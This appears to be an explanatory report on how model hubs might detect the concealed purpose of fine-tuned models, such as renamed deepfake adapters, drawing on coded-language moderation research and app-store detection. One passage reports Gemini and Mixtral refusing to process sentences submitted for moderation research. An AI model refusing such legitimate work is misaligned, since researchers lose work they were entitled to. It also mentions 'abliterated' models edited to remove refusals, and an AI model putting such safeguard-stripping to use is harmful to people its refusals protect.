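# Detecting concealed purpose in fine-tuned models shared on public hubs

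## How model hubs work and what they host

In July 2025, Hugging Face, the largest general-purpose website for sharing AI models, hosted an upload named "Test model" that someone had built to generate pictures of a particular real person. Neither the upload's page nor a search for that person's name would have revealed this, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported.

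Hugging Face is a model hub, a website where users upload, describe and download trained AI models. Anyone can open an account, and uploaders write their own descriptions. When a description is false, vague or missing, the hub's staff have only the model and whatever accompanies it to go on. This report is about whether a model's files, outputs, internal responses or weights can show what somebody made it for, and how often a hub would be wrong if it relied on that evidence.

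### What an upload contains

A trained model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Software turns a prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and produces a picture or the next word of a text. Training sets the weights. A computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Training a model from scratch takes enormous datasets and expensive hardware, so companies and research groups that can afford it produce base models, such as Stable Diffusion for images and Meta's Llama for text, and publish the weights. Most other people start from these models.

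Developers who start from a base model usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. The dataset might contain radiology reports, drawings in one style, or a few dozen photographs of one face. Full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the weights, often many gigabytes in size. Image hubs also host many LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which are much smaller files that store only the change to the weights. Transformer's 2025 investigation, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, pointed out that many of the "models" in the controversy it covered were strictly speaking adapters.

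The arithmetic behind adapters matters later, because it determines what a hub can read from the file. Take the weights of one layer as a matrix W with d rows and k columns. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the update. A LoRA adapter restricts the update to a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

B is a d × r matrix, and A is an r × k matrix. r caps the rank of the update, which is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the layer's output. During training, W stays fixed and only B and A change.

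Suppose d and k are both 1,024. A full update then has 1,048,576 numbers. With r = 8, B and A together have 16,384, one sixty-fourth as many. At two bytes per number, an adapter covering a hundred such layers takes up about 3.3 megabytes, against roughly 210 megabytes for a hundred full matrices. Such a small file can be enough because the base model can already draw faces at any angle and in any light, and the adapter only has to steer it towards one face.

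An adapter works only when loaded with a base model. The user chooses how strongly to apply it and can add a second adapter, so that the layer becomes W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂, where s₁ and s₂ set the strengths. The user can also use a compatible base model other than the one the adapter was trained on. Most of the adapters that Transformer discussed had file names or descriptions pairing them with image generators specialised in pornography. An adapter's effect therefore depends partly on a second file, which may be on another page or website.

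People also change models by editing the weights directly. An abliterated model is a language model edited this way to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 that their uploaders had openly tagged with terms such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

### What the hub adds

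Each model on Hugging Face has its own page, with the files, a discussion board and a model card. In the card, the uploader ideally describes what the model is for, what data went into it and where it fails. Tags make the page searchable, and some carry warnings. Visitors to a repository tagged "Not For All Audiences", for instance, must click through a notice first. The uploader can also gate the model, requiring people to log in, accept terms and share contact details before they download it. Meta went further with Llama 2, which Hugging Face released only to email addresses on a list from Meta.

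Many visitors try models in the browser without downloading anything, using a demo box on the model's page or a "Space", a small web application that runs on rented hardware at the hub. Civitai, a hub for image models, built its whole site around this convenience. Users rate the models and comment on them, and listings normally show large thumbnails of each model's output, which help moderators. An adapter on Hugging Face, by contrast, can be a bare file with a two-word title.

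Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023 (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). By September 2026 it had more than 3 million, along with 18 million users, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). That is a net gain of about 2,400 models a day, too many for a staff of ordinary size to examine one at a time. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023, when it already hosted tens of thousands of models and drew an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month (Gorwa and Veale, 2024).

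Nvidia, the chipmaker, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Fortune (2026), citing a securities filing, reported that Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the timetable was unchanged as of 4 December, provided regulators approve the deal. Huang, who runs Nvidia, promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder. He also lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia's engineers could improve, but gives no details.

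### How hubs moderate

Model hubs adopted their moderation practices from social media, where moderators judge posts. A model is harder to judge than a post. Gorwa and Veale, who studied the policies and public arguments of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, describe a model as partly content and partly an open-ended tool.

A model is content because people can extract material from it. Researchers have shown that GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also reproduce things it never stored word for word, such as a singer's voice, an illustrator's style, or a biography pieced together from scattered facts. UK law on child sexual abuse material already covers data that someone could convert into an indecent image, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that some generative models would fall under it. But a model is also a tool, and its uploader cannot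 foresee all its uses, let alone control them.

In 2022, a researcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, deployed the model on that board, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company had no content policy that covered the case. Three days later, its chief executive wrote on the model's discussion page that he disapproved, but that the model could stay if the uploader added disclaimers and switched off the browser demo. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and the model might indeed have been useful for research on detecting hate speech. Staff looked for a licence or an access gate that would limit it to research, could not find one, and blocked all access.

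That episode involved most of the methods Gorwa and Veale later catalogued. Hubs prefer to add friction rather than remove a model, by disabling the demo or the one-click deployment button, requiring a login, or keeping the model off the trending page. This deters casual visitors but does little to stop anyone prepared to download the file and run it elsewhere. Gorwa and Veale suggest that collecting contact details without verifying them may amount to "friction theatre".

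Licences also give hubs a way to restrict models. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, withdraw permission from anyone who uses a model for listed purposes, such as predicting criminality or making undeclared realistic images of people. Hugging Face also restricts uploads that breach an applicable licence, so it has to interpret each licence as well as its own rules. Licences are hard to enforce because most breaches happen on users' own computers. A hub can also cite a licence to justify a decision made on other grounds. Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face removed satirical models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, citing the licence of the underlying voice software, and apparently never discussed the decision in public.

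Automated checks mostly examine images. Under Civitai's 2023 rules, Amazon's image-recognition service scanned every uploaded image, and new images went to a human reviewer if they came from a model "marked as representing" a real person or a minor. Uploaders did the marking, and people who make sexual images of someone without consent have a strong incentive not to mark their models. Users also complained that the filters removed legitimate models and missed bad ones. Scanning images on the site also doesn't detect what people generate at home.

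For the rest, hubs rely on user reports. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, explains that flagging a model opens a discussion on its page, where the uploader can reply. If the community flags a model as high risk, the company considers lowering its visibility, asking the uploader to gate it or make it private, or disabling access. This public discussion gives uploaders a hearing that social media users seldom get, though Gorwa and Veale doubt that it can scale to every disputed model. Reporting also depends on someone recognising a model's purpose. In July 2025 Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of sexual deepfake models it had found there, and the company removed some and left others up. The listed models had explicit file names, but a name like "Test model" would give visitors no reason to report the file.

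Acting late does more harm with published models than with most services. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, it restored the earlier version for everyone. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot do that. There is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies they already have, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) stress in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models before they could disappear. Taking a model down still makes it much harder to get, but a hub that acts on the day of upload prevents far more copying than one that acts six months later.

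Gorwa and Veale end by suggesting that hubs look for problem models themselves, by scanning model cards for keywords, building classifiers that flag uploads for review, and hiring people to hunt for them. Keyword scans take little effort and catch uploaders who openly state what their model is for. When uploaders hide a model's purpose, hubs need evidence beyond what the uploader wrote.

### Capability, specialisation and purpose

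Before anyone can test for purpose, it helps to separate it from two things that are easier to measure.

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to make it. For example, a general-purpose image model may produce a passable likeness of a famous politician, given a long enough prompt and enough attempts, even if nobody planned for it to. Capability alone is a poor reason to suspect an upload, because popular base models have many capabilities that somebody could abuse.

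A fine-tuned model's specialisation is whatever fine-tuning made it do better or more readily than its base model. For example, a base image model asked for a picture of a little-known actor will draw a stranger. With an adapter trained on forty photographs of that actor, it will draw the right face at the first attempt. This difference is measurable and gives some evidence of what the person who trained the adapter wanted.

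Purpose is what the uploader made or offers the model for. Suppose a film studio trains an adapter to reproduce an actor's likeness, with the actor's consent, to touch up scenes, and a stranger trains an identical one to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Both adapters have the same specialisation, and if they were trained on the same photographs with the same settings, their weights are identical too. Only evidence outside the weights can distinguish them: who uploaded the adapter, which preview images came with it, what other files appear alongside it, and whether the actor agreed. Purpose therefore can't be measured directly and is always a judgement based on several kinds of evidence.

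Gorwa and Veale draw a related distinction between the intended, realised and potential uses of a model, and compare the three to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. They argue that intended use is the easiest for a hub to consider, since the title and model card usually state it. Assessing realised use requires monitoring the outside world, and assessing potential use requires foresight. When an uploader conceals a model's purpose, the hub can't rely on the title and model card, and is left with these two harder assessments.

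All of this is separate from the older security problem of scanning uploads for malicious code. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user opens the file, and a malicious dataset can attack the hub itself. Gil (2026), in the Gizmodo article *Hugging Face*, describes an intrusion that began when a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing pipeline and let the attacker run code on one of its servers. Malware scanners look for files that harm whoever opens them, but a deepfake adapter harms a third person by working exactly as its user wants. It can consist entirely of numbers in a safe format and pass every malware scan.

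### How to state a test's errors

Any test for harmful uploads makes two kinds of mistake, and a handful of terms keeps them apart. Take an invented hub with 10,000 uploads, 100 of them harmful under its rules, and an invented test that gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

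The base rate is the share of all uploads that are harmful, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful uploads that the test flags, here 90 in 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless uploads that the test flags, here 495 in 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged uploads that are harmful, here 90 in 585, or about 15%.

That last figure surprises people who have just heard "90%" and "5%". The test is decent, but harmless uploads outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, and a small slice of a very large group is still a lot of models. Run the same test on a collection where 1,000 of the 10,000 uploads are harmful and it flags 900 of them along with 450 harmless ones, which brings precision up to 67% with no improvement in the test at all. With base rate p, recall R and false positive rate F, the general formula is

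precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Most tests produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the hub acts. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a test scores a random harmful upload above a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful uploads score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful upload scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing methods in a laboratory but a weak guide to how many innocent uploaders a hub would accuse.

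The base rate on real hubs is the least certain of these numbers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that systematic data on the prevalence of harms from AI-generated content remain limited. The available counts are partial. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified over 34,000 downloadable model variants intended to generate images of identifiable people, the overwhelming majority on Civitai. The 6,500 language models that Stokel-Walker counted are roughly 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face. Some of their uploaders may have had legitimate reasons for removing refusals, and a count of tags misses uploaders who chose not to add one.

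## What the moderation of coded language and dual-use apps has shown

For more than a decade, social media moderators have dealt with people who word their posts so that their intended audience will understand but a moderator will not act, much as an uploader might leave a revealing tag off a model. Researchers have measured how well this works, how well software detects it, and whom the software flags by mistake. Others have looked for phone apps that people use to spy on or harass each other. Apps are the closer comparison because an app, like a model, does something when a person runs it.

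### Three ways to hide a meaning

Here, a euphemism is a substitute word that insiders understand, such as "ice" for methamphetamine. The speaker changes only that word, so the rest of the sentence often reveals what it means. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a complaint that ice is less pure than its vendors claim, which would be an unusual complaint about frozen water. "Algospeak" is the popular name for swaps and misspellings aimed at automated filters, such as "seggs" for "sex", which human readers usually understand at once.

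A dog whistle has an innocent reading and a coded one. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a politician attacking "cosmopolitan" elites. Most listeners hear "worldly", while some antisemites hear "Jewish". Because the innocent reading fits the sentence, the surrounding words don't expose the coded one. The boundary between dog whistles and euphemisms is loose, and the paper's glossary includes arbitrary stand-ins that white supremacists invented for slurs to get past filters.

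Vague wording can conceal a purpose using ordinary words in their ordinary senses, without any code. For example, a driver might ask a police officer, "Is there some way to take care of it here?" The officer may be nearly certain that the driver is offering a bribe but still be unable to prove it.

Each practice requires different evidence. A moderator who learns the code word can catch a euphemism, but catching a dog whistle also requires knowing something about the speaker and the audience. Vague wording, such as the model title "Test model", contains nothing to decode, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

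### Why deniability pays

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, use the driver's bribe to explain why people speak this way when plain speech would be clearer. The driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. Let q be the share of officers who are honest, c₀ the cost of the bribe, c₁ the cost of the ticket and c₂ the cost of an arrest for bribery, with c₀ smaller than c₁ and c₁ smaller than c₂. A corrupt officer will take up a hint. An honest one will recognise the hint too, but will make an arrest only if the offer is open enough to prove in court. The expected costs are then

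say nothing: c₁

make a veiled offer: qc₁ + (1 − q)c₀

make an open offer: qc₂ + (1 − q)c₀

With some invented prices, a $50 bribe, a $200 ticket and an arrest that costs $5,000, the choice looks like this when 90% of officers are honest:

| The driver | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| makes a veiled offer | $50 | $200 | $185 |
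| makes an open offer | $50 | $5,000 | $4,505 |

In this model, the veiled offer beats silence as long as any officers are corrupt. The open offer beats silence only when q, the share of honest officers, is below (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀), which is about 3% at these prices.

The result depends on honest officers needing more proof than corrupt ones. Pinker and colleagues show that if both kinds of officer respond to directness in the same linear way, the driver does best by either keeping quiet or being blunt, never by hinting. They argue that honest officers need more proof because some innocent drivers say the same things as guilty ones and mean nothing by them. An officer who arrests everyone who says them will arrest some innocent drivers and may face a complaint of false arrest, so innocent use of these words also protects guilty drivers.

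Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for indirect speech*, argue that indirect speech is generally useful when the speaker is unsure whether the hearer is cooperative or antagonistic. Someone posting in public faces both kinds of hearer at once, since followers and moderators read the same words. The formulas also suggest that harsher penalties may do little, because the arrest cost c₂ does not appear in the veiled speaker's expected cost. A platform that doubles its punishments therefore changes nothing for that speaker. It has to either act on weaker hints, which means accusing more innocent people, or find evidence besides the words. The model is theoretical, with assumed payoffs, and nobody has fitted it to moderation data, but the same trade-off appears throughout the experiments.

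### What people do after a ban

In 2012 Instagram began restricting hashtags that promoted eating disorders, blocking searches for some and putting warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had moved to misspelt versions of the restricted tags, which grew more elaborate over time. Participation and support for eating disorders were 15 to 30% higher around the variants, and the accompanying tags expressed more self-harm. A follow-up study of more than two million posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor et al., 2017), also found that spelling variation became more frequent.

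These data cannot establish that the ban backfired. The most committed users are the most likely to follow a tag through several misspellings, so the variants would look more extreme even if the ban had deterred everyone else. The posts do show that a fixed list of words goes out of date, and that the replacements are harder to list than the originals.

People with nothing harmful to hide also use coded language. In interviews in June and July 2022, nineteen TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada described how they used algospeak. Most believed that automated checks looked for particular words in captions, hashtags and on-screen text, and some thought the checks covered speech too. One sex educator whispered the names of body parts. Others captioned a clip "fake body" because they thought this would stop the system from classifying bare skin as nudity. Their accounts of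 how TikTok's moderation works are guesses, since the company doesn't disclose enough for outsiders to check them.

The interviewers found these people by searching TikTok for 70 known algospeak terms and contacting 198 creators. They left out videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate what share of algospeak is harmless. The interviews do show that some people with harmless purposes use it out of caution. One creator used a picture of corn to refer to pornography in educational videos, and someone advertising pornography might use the same picture. As more educators adopt a code word, its use becomes weaker evidence that anyone else using it has a harmful purpose.

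### A detector that fills in the blank

When code words keep changing, moderators want software that finds the new ones. Zhu and colleagues built a program for this that needs no examples of euphemisms to learn from. Its inputs are a large collection of posts and a list of plain terms for the forbidden things, such as the formal names of drugs.

The program first collects every sentence that contains one of the plain terms and blanks the term out. It then uses BERT, a language model that Google trained to predict missing words and that Zhu and colleagues trained further on the same posts. For each blank, BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. Some sentences are too vague to help, such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", which could end in "jobs" or "him". The program therefore keeps a sentence only if BERT's five most likely words for the blank include at least one of the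 plain terms.

Finally, it adds up each word's probabilities across the sentences it kept. If h(c, m) is the probability of word c in the blank of sentence m, the word's weight is

w(c) = Σₘ h(c, m)

The program treats the words with the highest weights as candidate euphemisms. In an invented example, it has kept two sentences, "He is a former ___ addict" and "Two people overdosed on ___ last night". BERT gives "dope" probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08, which add up to a weight of 0.18, and gives "soup" probabilities near zero. But "alcohol" gets 0.15 and 0.06, for a weight of 0.21, so it ranks above "dope" even though it is not a euphemism.

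Zhu and colleagues tested the program on about 1.27 million posts from drug-related Reddit forums and checked its answers against a slang list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Five of the top ten candidates were on the list, as were 36 of the top hundred. Without the step that discards uninformative sentences, the figures fell to three and 26. Of the top hundred candidates, 20 counted as correct for posts about weapons and 19 for posts about sex. These scores slightly understate the program's accuracy because the official lists are incomplete. The researchers reviewed ten of the highest-ranked drug candidates that had been marked wrong and judged only five to be real mistakes. The other five included "alcohol" and "cigarettes", which users mentioned alongside illegal drugs and in much the same way.

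A second program estimates what each code word refers to. It blanks out the code word, discards sentences that don't seem to be about drugs, and classifies the rest by which drug name would best fill the blank. With 33 drug names to choose from, its first answer was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing. That accuracy could help a moderator who doesn't know what a word means, but it is far too low to justify removing a post.

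The method has several limitations. It can only propose words already in BERT's vocabulary, so it can find an old word with a new meaning but not a newly invented spelling, which is what the Instagram users turned to. It needs plenty of posts in which people still use the plain term. It did much worse in preliminary tests on hate speech, where Zhu and colleagues suspect that posters use slurs too loosely for the context to show what they mean. They could not measure recall, because a word on the official list may never occur in the posts, or may occur only in its everyday sense. They also had no data from people who were deliberately trying to escape detection. They argue, sensibly but without testing it, that such people would have to change the context as well, and so would confuse their own readers.

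The program cannot detect dog whistles, for a more basic reason. It relies on the surrounding words, which still indicate heroin when somebody writes "dope", but a sentence about cosmopolitan elites gives no comparable clue to its coded meaning.

### Language models as readers

Large language models are trained on internet text, including articles that explain coded terms, so they can use outside knowledge to interpret a sentence. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3 on their glossary of 340 dog whistles. When asked only what a term meant, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers. When the prompt first defined "dog whistle" and then asked what the term "secretly" meant, the figure rose to 54.3%. Across all prompts, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of answers for politicians' language but only 29.4% for internet slang, which changes faster and is where moderators most need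 help.

They also tested software that has no such knowledge. They filled the gaps in 237 hateful sentence templates with ordinary names for a group, slurs or dog whistles. Perspective, a widely used Google service that estimates how toxic a reader would find a text, scored the dog-whistle versions lower, although the sentences were otherwise identical. Some slurs also scored lower than the neutral name for the same group, perhaps because the service didn't connect them with any group.

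Recognising a known term in a real sentence is a separate skill. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models and 62 paid crowd workers on 100 sentences, half of which contained dog whistles. The workers correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present 66.8% of the time. GPT-4 scored 85.0% without examples, and Gemini scored 86.7% with a few. When the models also had to find the term and define it, the best score was Gemini's 73.5%.

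Kruk and colleagues then gave the models an easier task, supplying the term and its coded meaning and asking which of ten sentences used it that way. They repeated the question several times and kept only the answers that never changed. GPT-4's precision on the coded sentences reached about 96%, though recall fell somewhat. They ran this procedure on 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress, each containing a possible dog whistle, and it picked out 16,550. When they checked 400 of these by hand, precision was 85.3%, or 89.4% if they also counted terms with a coded meaning that the glossary lacked. Some drop is expected when a method moves from a small hand-built test to a large, messy collection, where coded uses may well be rarer.

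Newer language models recognize drug slang much better than word lists do. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tweets from September 2022. "Fenty" can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand, and only 6.7% of the 492 tweets containing it were about opioids. A word list that flags all of them has perfect recall but a precision of 6.7%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high. For "fenty", the best word list scored 0.126 and the four language models scored between 0.824 and 0.972. For "smack", which hardly ever meant heroin, the best list scored 0.009 and the models between 0.540 and 0.862.

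Carpenter and colleagues also tested whether the models could handle unfamiliar slang. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same slang words innocently, and replaced the slang with Pokémon names. On average, the models found 58.7% of the opioid tweets from context alone (recall), and 98.1% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids (precision).

However, half the tweets in that test were about opioids, a far higher share than on a real platform. The averages imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%, or roughly one of the 80 tweets that were not about opioids. If only 1% of tweets were about opioids, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 34%. That estimate is too uncertain to use for planning because it rests on a single tweet. People also find these judgements difficult. Two of the researchers labelled the same 2,000 tweets, and their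 agreement after allowing for chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect).

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, a small Qwen model had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of the two. Hostility that uses no code is even harder to detect. *SoftHateBench* (2026) covers posts that argue against a group in terms chosen to comply with a platform's rules, and current moderation systems perform poorly on them.

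Safety filters can also interfere with moderation. Gemini refused to process some of the sentences that Kruk and colleagues submitted, even with its harassment and hate filters turned off, and Mixtral, an open language model, refused others. A hub that uses a commercial model to read suspicious descriptions may get no answer for the ones it most needs to check.

### Who bears the errors

The people these systems wrongly flag mostly have an honest reason to use the same words. Most of the remaining false positives that Kruk and colleagues found came from speakers discussing or criticising a coded meaning. In a 2001 speech, a congresswoman warned that Muslims feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. The system grouped her with a senator who, in the researchers' view, had used "terrorists" as a dog whistle.

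The TikTok creators reported similar problems. One made educational videos about sexual assault, and the platform classified a video as harassment and removed it because it contained the written word "harassment." Similar videos stayed up when the creator disguised the word. The platform also removed a sex educator's video with an anatomical diagram, while more explicit material, the educator said, stayed up. These are complaints from people who felt wronged, and they give no error rate. But the mechanism is the one Kruk and colleagues documented, in which a system reacts to a subject without recognizing the speaker's purpose in raising it.

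Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with affection or pride, are the hardest case, because the same sentence can be friendly or hateful depending on who wrote it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems, four built for moderation and four general language models, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community, and all of them did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. As a group, the moderation systems did no better than the general models. In systems that allowed the policy to be set in the prompt, the researchers added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions.

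Part of that gap may come from the set-up. The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which a moderator usually doesn't know. Chance and Chang also had to interpret some systems' outputs, counting any "unsafe" verdict from Meta's LlamaGuard 3 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. Neither explains why the errors fall most heavily on Black speakers. Chance and Chang cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers treated markers of African American English as signs of toxicity. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn of the same risk in their own glossary, where one racist dog whistle, "baby mama", began as an ordinary expression in that dialect. They add that the innocent meaning may well be more common for most of their entries.

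Kendra Calhoun, an anthropology professor, studies how people word their posts to avoid TikTok's filters. She told Yates, an editor at the University of Illinois, that the platform's moderation disproportionately affects already marginalised people. Filters that react to subjects such as race, sex and suicide would likely have this effect, because some people need to discuss those subjects much more than others.

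### Judging an app by what it does

An app store's staff can watch what an app does, which a moderator cannot do with a post. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla et al., 2014) presents CHABADA, a system that compares each Android app with others that have similar descriptions. No single action is suspicious in itself, because what counts as normal depends on the app's description. For example, a weather app would normally read the phone's location but not send text messages, and the reverse is true of a messaging app.

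CHABADA first sorts the descriptions into topics, using a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. It then clusters apps that have a similar mix of topics. For each app, it lists the functions in the code that need the user's permission, such as reading contacts or sending texts. Without needing examples of malicious apps, it learns the usual pattern of these functions in each cluster and ranks the cluster's apps by how far they depart from that pattern.

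Gorla and colleagues ran their system, CHABADA, on about 22,500 apps from Google's store and inspected the five most unusual apps in each of the 32 clusters. They found covert behaviour in 26% of those apps and dubious behaviour in another 13%. In a separate test, the system flagged 56% of known malicious apps and 16% of ordinary ones. Comparing each app with similar ones helped, since the system caught fewer malicious apps when it treated all the apps as one group. It would still be too inaccurate to judge apps automatically, because in a store where 1% of apps were malicious, only about 3.5% of the apps it flagged would be malicious. Unusual apps are worth inspecting, but most turn out to have an innocent explanation.

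The approach has two weaknesses that a better classifier wouldn't fix. If most apps in a cluster misbehave in the same way, the honest app is the outlier. And an app that does what its description promises will pass even if people use it to hurt others, as when a jealous husband uses a phone tracker meant for parents to follow his wife.

Roundy and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks*, found a way to look for apps that people use to attack others. They used installation records from more than 50 million Android devices and started with a small set of apps known to be used for spying on a partner. Their algorithm, CreepRank, gives an app a high score if it appears unusually often on the same phones as the known apps, with a correction to keep very rare apps from scoring high by chance. It doesn't use the app's description or code. The method relies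 on guilt by association, the idea that people who install one app for harassing someone tend to install others.

The researchers examined the 1,000 highest-scoring apps and judged that 857 had a part in interpersonal attacks. Besides spyware, they found tools for bombarding someone with messages, faking a caller's identity and hiding evidence. They reported 1,095 apps to Google, which removed 813. Finding 857 such apps in 1,000 is a high yield for a method that starts from a handful of examples, but the 1,000 came from the very top of a long list, and precision would be lower further down.

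Some of the high-scoring apps claimed to protect people from spying and harassment. They may score highly because victims and suspicious partners install them, and abusers may install them too, to learn what a victim could use. An automatic ban based on association would therefore take defensive tools away from people in danger, much as a word filter removes the educator's video about assault. Roundy and colleagues could tell defensive apps from abusive ones because they used the scores to decide what to inspect and then examined the apps themselves.

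### From posts and apps to models

Deniability works in much the same way on model hubs. An uploader who wants to reach people looking for sexual deepfakes without alerting the hub's staff benefits from a label that many harmless uploads share. Stricter penalties for explicit labels will mostly encourage vaguer ones. Keyword filters would also flag uploads from people working on the problem, such as an honestly described detector for abusive images.

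The language tools carry over less well because they rely on context. Zhu and colleagues' program drew on more than a million posts of running conversation, and the models in the opioid test received whole tweets. An adapter with a two-word title and an empty model card provides no such context. Where an uploader has written a full description, a current language model should be far better than a word list at interpreting it, but uploaders with something to hide have good reason to write less.

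In principle, a hub could apply CHABADA's central idea by comparing adapters described as watercolour styles and looking for one that does something the rest do not. The hard part is deciding what to compare. Android has a fixed list of sensitive functions, which a program can find by reading an app's code. An image model has no such list, and an adapter's output changes with the prompt and settings, so a hub would have to choose its own measurements. Guilt by association would also need different data, because a hub can record what an account downloads but not which files people combine on their own computers.

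Despite these difficulties, a hub has an advantage over the moderators of posts because it can test what a model does. A poster can easily change a word as long as friends still understand it, and the post then contains nothing else to examine, but a model has to keep working for its intended users. An uploader can rename a likeness adapter in seconds, but the adapter must still draw its subject's face when given the right prompt. The hub's staff can run it and measure how it differs from its base model.

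## What names, files and lineage reveal about an upload

In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Uploaders had a short grace period before their models disappeared. Some users had begun saving copies earlier that month, when the company first signalled a change, and they worked faster after the announcement. They coordinated in a chat channel with hundreds of members, some of whom shared software for uploading the saved models to Hugging Face in batches.

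The group re-uploaded the models under titles like "LORA" and "Test model", so nothing on the hub identified them. Because this also hid the models from people who wanted them, the group kept an index on a separate website that listed each copy with its original name and sample pictures.

A 404 Media reporter found the copies with help from Wagner and Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), they had analysed public records, collected before the ban, of more than 230,000 Civitai models. They gave the reporter a spreadsheet of the deleted models that listed each one's name, former address and SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. The reporter looked up these entries in the re-uploaders' index and found over 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000. Hugging Face did not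 reply to the reporter's questions about how it planned to moderate the copies.

### Matching files by their hashes

SHA-256 is a published procedure that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible hashes, so in practice two different files never share one. The file's name and the page around it don't affect the hash, so an adapter renamed from a celebrity's name to "Test model" keeps the same one.

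A hub can match files by hash without the re-uploaders' index, because it holds every file and can compute the hashes itself. It can then compare them with a list from another hub. A match gives it whatever the other hub recorded about the original, such as the title, preview images and tags. If the file's own page is blank, these records add a great deal of evidence about its purpose, and collecting them takes almost no effort.

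A match proves that two files are identical, but it doesn't show that the original deserved removal. The vast majority of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities, but two depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media pointed out that people might want those for satire. A hub that deletes every match adopts the other hub's removal decisions, including mistaken ones and any based on rules the first hub doesn't share.

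Hashing also finds only exact copies, because similar files do not have similar hashes. If someone compresses an adapter, it will still draw the same face, but its hash will be unrelated to the original's. The same goes for a merged model, and for a second adapter that someone else trains on the same person's photographs.

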